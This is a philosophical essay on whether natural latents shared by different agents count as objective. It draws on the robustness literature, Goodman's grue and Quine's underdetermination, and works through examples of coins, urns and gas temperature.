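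Agents can share a concept that corresponds to nothing in the world. Suppose Alice and a colleague are both nearly certain that a channel copies messages, but it actually scrambles them. Both use the message as their latent and they agree perfectly, but no message gets through. Conversely, if the channel copies messages and Bob is nearly certain that it scrambles them, a message gets through but he has no latent for it. In *Objectivity as Independence*, Reutlinger (2021) draws a similar distinction between epistemic objectivity, which concerns evidence and the hypotheses it supports, and ontological objectivity, which means existence independent of any mind.

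### The argument for objectivity

We can set out the case for calling a natural latent objective in five steps:

1. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X1 and X2.
2. Each has a latent that fully explains the dependence between X1 and X2.
3. A natural latent over X1 and X2 exists.
4. The same latent remains natural under other priors.
5. The latent is therefore objective.

The translation theorem shows that each agent can compute a natural latent from their own latents if the agents make the same predictions, both agents' latents fully explain the dependence among the observables, and a natural latent exists. Whether this makes the latent objective depends on what objectivity means. Reutlinger starts from a definition by the philosopher Robert Nozick: "an objective fact is one that is invariant under all admissible transformations". A bottle's shape is objective in this sense because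 it stays the same when we turn or move the bottle. A review of Nozick's book in The New York Review of Books gives the example of temperature scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures but preserve certain relationships between them. If one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Equivalent latents are invariant in a similar way, since translating between them changes the labels but keeps the information.

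Reutlinger objects that Nozick's definition makes objectivity too easy to achieve. Someone's political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, but this does not make them objective. Constants such as the number 7 pose a similar problem for natural latents. They are invariant under any change of prior, and only the mediation condition excludes them.

To repair the definition, Reutlinger asks what stays fixed and what varies. A fact is independent of another if it would hold whether or not the other did, and a claim of independence must specify the alternatives being considered, called a contrast class. For scientific evidence, Reutlinger's alternatives are other scientists and other methods. For latents, they would be other priors, and perhaps other senses or other ways of dividing the data. Objectivity then comes in degrees, since a latent that stays the same across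 all the alternatives on a list is more objective than one that stays the same across only some of them.

### Agreement with a common cause

Two agents may make the same predictions because they are both right, or because they have the same senses, work at the same scale, or learned from the same data. Neural networks trained on the same web pages are an obvious example of agents with shared data.

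Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, called a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it. Such results are appealing because if five independent methods each have a 10% chance of misleading us, the chance that all five do is only 1 in 100,000. But if there is also a 1% chance of a fault that affects all of them, the chance of a shared error stays above 1%, however many methods we add. Wimsatt called the mistake of assuming independence where there is none "illusory robustness".

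Biologists had this kind of problem with the mesosome, a bag-like structure that appeared in early electron micrographs of bacteria. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* recounts that its presence turned out to depend on how they had prepared the samples. Any number of observers could have inferred the same latent from those images and made the same predictions about the next one, but their agreement would have been evidence about the preparation.

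Requiring the agents to have nothing in common would be too strict. On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests did not, even if it resembles them in every other respect. Schupbach points out that the experiments on Brownian motion, the jostling of small particles in a fluid, were mostly very similar to one another. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw the motion in the pollen of one plant and suspected that the shape of the grains caused it. Brown then found it in other pollens, and later in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause.

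If we suspect that two networks share a latent because they read the same text, we should look for it in a network that read different text. If we suspect that the latent depends on human senses, we should look for it in a system with other sensors. Temperature does well on such tests because we can measure it through different physical processes, using a column of mercury, the resistance of a wire or the radiation from a hot surface. Images and captions are a weaker test because people chose what to photograph and then wrote about it.

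This answers the objection only for the rivals we have thought of. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen note in *Robustness analysis* (2023) that even defenders of the method accept that a result may come from an unquestioned assumption that everyone shares.

### Agents without an explanation

The argument also assumes that both agents explain the whole dependence between X1 and X2. Someone could instead predict coin flips with the formula (k+1)/(n+2), without positing a coin or an urn.

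This objection is weaker than it seems. To use the formula, the agent must remember the number of heads, k, and the number of flips, n. Once we know these, nothing else about the first batch helps us predict the second, so the agent's memory is a mediator. Likewise, any system that uses what it has stored about X1 to predict X2 as well as X1 allows must have stored a mediator, which determines every redund. The requirement therefore covers any agent that predicts well enough, even if it explains nothing.

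However, a system can determine a latent without having a concept of it. A hard disk that stores the velocity of every molecule in one region of a gas determines the temperature, but nothing on the disk corresponds to temperature until somebody calculates it. The agents might similarly use latents that are full explanations but not natural, and never separate out the part those latents have in common.

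Wentworth and Lorell suggest two pressures that would lead agents to represent the natural latent itself. A system that must pass information through a narrow channel will tend to keep only what it needs for prediction, which favors a natural latent because it is the smallest mediator. A system that must cope with losing any single input will tend to rely on information present in all of them, which favors a natural latent because it is also the largest redund. Wentworth and Lorell present these as intuitive expectations and do not prove them.

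Limited capacity can also lead agents to keep different latents. For example, Bob might save memory by discarding a latent for the channel's message while Alice keeps hers. The need to compress favours the same latent in both only if they already expect roughly the same things.

### Temperature for observers who coarse-grain differently

A gas has too many molecules for anyone to record them all in full, so every observer coarse-grains, recording some features of the molecules and ignoring the rest. If the natural latent depended on which features the observer chose to record, we could hardly call it a property of the gas.

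Suppose Alice records the exact velocity of each molecule along one axis, and Bob records only whether that velocity exceeds a fixed threshold in either direction. If the threshold is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the velocities, each of Bob's records contains about 65% as much information about the temperature as Alice's. In a region of 10^18 molecules, about 40 cubic millimetres of air, both arrive at the same latent, the temperature, which Alice can determine to within about 1.4 parts in a billion and Bob to within about 1.8.

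If two regions are independent given the temperature, then so are any summary of one and any summary of the other. Coarse-graining each region separately therefore preserves mediation. It can break redundancy, because a summary may omit what we need to read off the latent. So a latent that is natural over the full record is also natural over any coarser record from which we can still read it.

Some coarse-grainings lose the temperature. In an ideal gas at equilibrium, the molecules' positions are unrelated to the temperature, so an observer who recorded only positions would have no use for the concept. An observer who used the velocities of ten molecules per region would typically misjudge the temperature by about 45%. Some thermodynamic quantities depend on the coarse-graining even when the temperature does not. If Bob sorted velocities into narrow bins and then halved their width, the entropy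 he calculated would rise by about one bit for each velocity he recorded, while his estimate of the temperature would barely change.

The invariance of temperature therefore has limits, which we can state without mentioning anyone's beliefs. The observer must record something about the motion of enough molecules and must keep data from separate regions apart. Wimsatt's method includes finding where an invariance fails as well as where it holds.

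### A grue-like division of the observables

The requirement to keep regions apart is harder to justify. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if we examine it before some future date and find it green, or if we don't examine it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Suppose a mine produces either only green stones or only blue ones, and X1 and X2 are the colours of two stones, one examined before the date and one after. The colour of the mine's stones is an exact natural latent that carries one bit.

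A speaker who uses "grue" and "bleen" describes a green mine as one whose stones are grue before the date and bleen afterwards. This description only relabels the values of each observable, so every entropy is unchanged and the same latent is still natural. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

The definition of a natural latent also doesn't rule out expecting the stones to stay grue. After a green first stone, Bob, who expects this, would predict a blue second one, while Alice would predict green. Each has an exact natural latent under their own prior. They infer their latent's value from the first stone in the same way, but from the second stone in opposite ways. Observing the second stone will show which of them is wrong.

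Dividing the data differently is more damaging. Suppose a third observer records the colour of the first stone and whether the second stone matches it. These two facts determine both colours, so the observer has the same information as Alice and can make the same predictions about the stones. But the second stone always matches, so the new observables share no information and the natural latent is empty. In the channel example, the same change removes a million bits. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, and we replace X2 with a list of the places where the two strings differ, the message is no longer a natural latent.

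The best reply appeals to what physical instruments can record. A detector that examines only the second stone can record its colour, but it needs information about the first stone to record a match. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture their observables as separated in time or space, although their proofs don't require it. If we admit only divisions that separate instruments could record, we exclude the one based on matches.

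Goodman would have pointed out that the definitions are symmetrical, since we can define the second colour in terms of the first colour and the match. That is true, but our definitions do not affect where an instrument has to be to detect something. The reply therefore depends on an assumption about the physical world that the theorem does not contain.

Even if we consider only divisions that separate instruments could record, many remain. For example, there are about 2^1994 ways to choose 1,000 of 2,000 coin flips as the first batch. An agent with an exchangeable prior ignores the order of results, so all these divisions are equivalent for that agent, and the bias has the same errors under each. For an agent who is certain that each flip has a 90% chance of matching the one before, two successive batches share 0.531 bits of information, but the odd-numbered and even-numbered flips share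 about 422 bits, so these two divisions need very different latents. We could therefore require a latent to remain natural under changes of division as well as changes of prior. The bias would meet this requirement for every agent with an exchangeable prior.

Having to choose a division does not by itself make a latent subjective. Debs and Redhead (2007), in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, argue that physics depends on convention but may still represent the world objectively. Once we fix X1 and X2 and the probabilities over them, we do not choose which latents are natural. A claim that a latent is objective should therefore include the division, just as a claim about speed should include the frame of reference.

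### Which priors count

Ideally, a latent would be natural under every possible prior. No latent can be, as long as each observable has at least two possible values:

1. One possible prior treats X1 and X2 as independent and gives every combination of their values a positive probability, so under this prior every redund is a constant.
2. Another possible prior is certain that X1 and X2 match, but not what their value is. A constant leaves that dependence unexplained, so it fails to mediate.

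Some priors must therefore be excluded, and whether a latent is invariant depends heavily on which ones. With coin flips, the long-run frequency of heads is natural for every agent with an exchangeable prior, but not for an agent who expects each flip to resemble the last. For priors over programs, we would have to choose a set of universal machines.

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about scientific models since 1966. That year, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins proposed deriving the same result from several models that simplify nature in different ways but share a biological assumption. He hoped to find truth at "the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that such a result may only reflect "something common among the frameworks". Agreement among agents with exchangeable priors is a clear example. The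 agents may disagree completely about how often a coin will land heads, but they all assume that the order of the flips doesn't matter, and de Finetti's theorem derives the latent from that assumption alone.

There is nothing remarkable about a hundred exchangeable priors agreeing on something that follows from what they have in common, so their agreement doesn't make it more likely to be true. People often feel that a conclusion is more likely to be true if several models lead to it, because their agreement would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Harris considers this intuition misleading.

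We may still learn something by checking several priors. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, argues that when a result survives the removal of one assumption, modellers should become more confident that it depends on the remaining assumptions. If the frequency is a natural latent under both Alice's uniform prior and a lopsided one, we have some reason to think that the shape of the prior is irrelevant. Orzack, Sober and McLoone have objected that this amounts to learning a tautology, which should not change anyone's probabilities. Lehtinen replies that real modellers don't already know all the consequences of their assumptions. That is a fair defence of the practice, but Lehtinen accepts that this confirmation is not empirical. It can make us more confident that exchangeability leads to a shared latent, but not that the machine's flips are exchangeable.

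Comparing imagined priors on paper is therefore mathematics, whereas finding that existing agents have the same latent is evidence about the world, though shared causes may weaken that evidence. Harris (2025) draws a similar contrast in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepting Schupbach's account for experiments but doubting that it fits most cases where scientists compare models.

### From invariance to independence

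A latent can be natural under every prior in a large class and still misrepresent the world. Suppose a machine prints alternating heads and tails, and a hidden coin toss decides which comes first. The odd-numbered results then determine the even-numbered ones, so the two groups share one bit of information. Every agent with an exchangeable prior is certain that the long-run frequency of heads explains whatever the groups share, but that frequency is always one half, so it carries no information about the shared bit.

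Reutlinger requires that there be no evidence of defeaters, which would undermine the claim to objectivity. A thousand coin flips that alternate between heads and tails would be such evidence. But agents with exchangeable priors can't take the alternation into account, because their predictions depend only on how many heads and tails they have seen. To notice the problem, someone has to drop the assumption of exchangeability.

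We might try to avoid the choice of priors by requiring a latent to be natural under the true probabilities, but this has an odd result for the coin machine. If the machine contains a coin with a bias of 0.6, the true probabilities are those of an agent certain of that bias, so a constant is a perfect natural latent. The 3.9 bits that the two batches share under Alice's prior come entirely from her uncertainty. The same applies to a single container of gas at a known temperature.

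If the probabilities describe frequencies in the world rather than anyone's beliefs, bias and temperature are natural latents only if they vary, as bias does in a spreadsheet of many coin machines. Across many containers, or in one container over a year, when one region is fast-moving, the others tend to be too. These frequencies don't depend on what anyone believes, so here we can reasonably say that the latent marks a feature of the world. We still have to choose which machines or containers to count, but temperature remains a natural latent under most such choices, provided that the containers differ enough in temperature for their regions to be correlated.

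### Interests and categories

A natural latent need not be one that anyone cares about. A cook wants to know whether the water is boiling, and a chemist may want its exact temperature. The theorem gives a good answer here to the worry that interests determine concepts. If we can read the cook's category off each part of the water, it is a redund, and the temperature determines it. How much of the natural latent the cook keeps depends on the cook's interests, and the chemist can easily work out what the cook means.

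Other categories depend more deeply on interests. A gardener may call a thistle a weed and a beekeeper may not, even if they agree on everything they can observe about the plant. We can't determine whether the thistle is a weed from any latent over its leaves and roots. But if X1 and X2 are the plants that the gardener pulls up in spring and in autumn, the gardener's idea of a weed may well be a natural latent over them. Both people could then agree on what the gardener means by "weed", which would be an objective fact about the gardener.

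Interests also influence which observables people compare. The traits that cats everywhere share may be natural over a lot of data, but knowing the habits of one particular cat is more useful to a mouse. The theorem doesn't rank latents by importance, so two agents could each have only natural latents and still have few in common, because they attend to different parts of the world. This is much less serious than being unable to translate each other's concepts, since the agents could learn them by looking at the same data.

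### What the theorem leaves of Quine's problem

Quine asked whether two theories could agree on every observation and still differ in more than terminology. The translation theorem limits how far such theories can diverge. If a natural latent exists, every mediator, meaning every full explanation of the data, must contain it. But the theorem does not select one explanation, because a mediator can also contain anything else.

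The coin and urn example shows how much disagreement this leaves. If the machine runs forever, Alice and Bob share the long-run frequency of heads as an exact natural latent, and they agree on how likely each value of it is. But Alice believes the frequency caused the results, while Bob believes the results gradually determined the frequency.

The contradiction is substantive, because the two accounts differ about what would happen if someone interfered. If the machine prints ten heads in a row by itself, Alice and Bob both give heads a probability of 11/12 on the next flip. Now suppose someone forces the first ten results to be heads, either by placing the coin by hand or by making the machine draw a blue ball each time. Bob still gives heads a probability of 11/12, since the urn now holds eleven blue balls and one red. Alice gives it one half, because placing a coin by hand provides no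 evidence about its bias.

Such an experiment could distinguish the coin from the urn, so they are rivals in Quine's sense only for observers who cannot interfere with the machine. For those observers, the theorem guarantees a shared concept of the frequency but does not determine what produces it.
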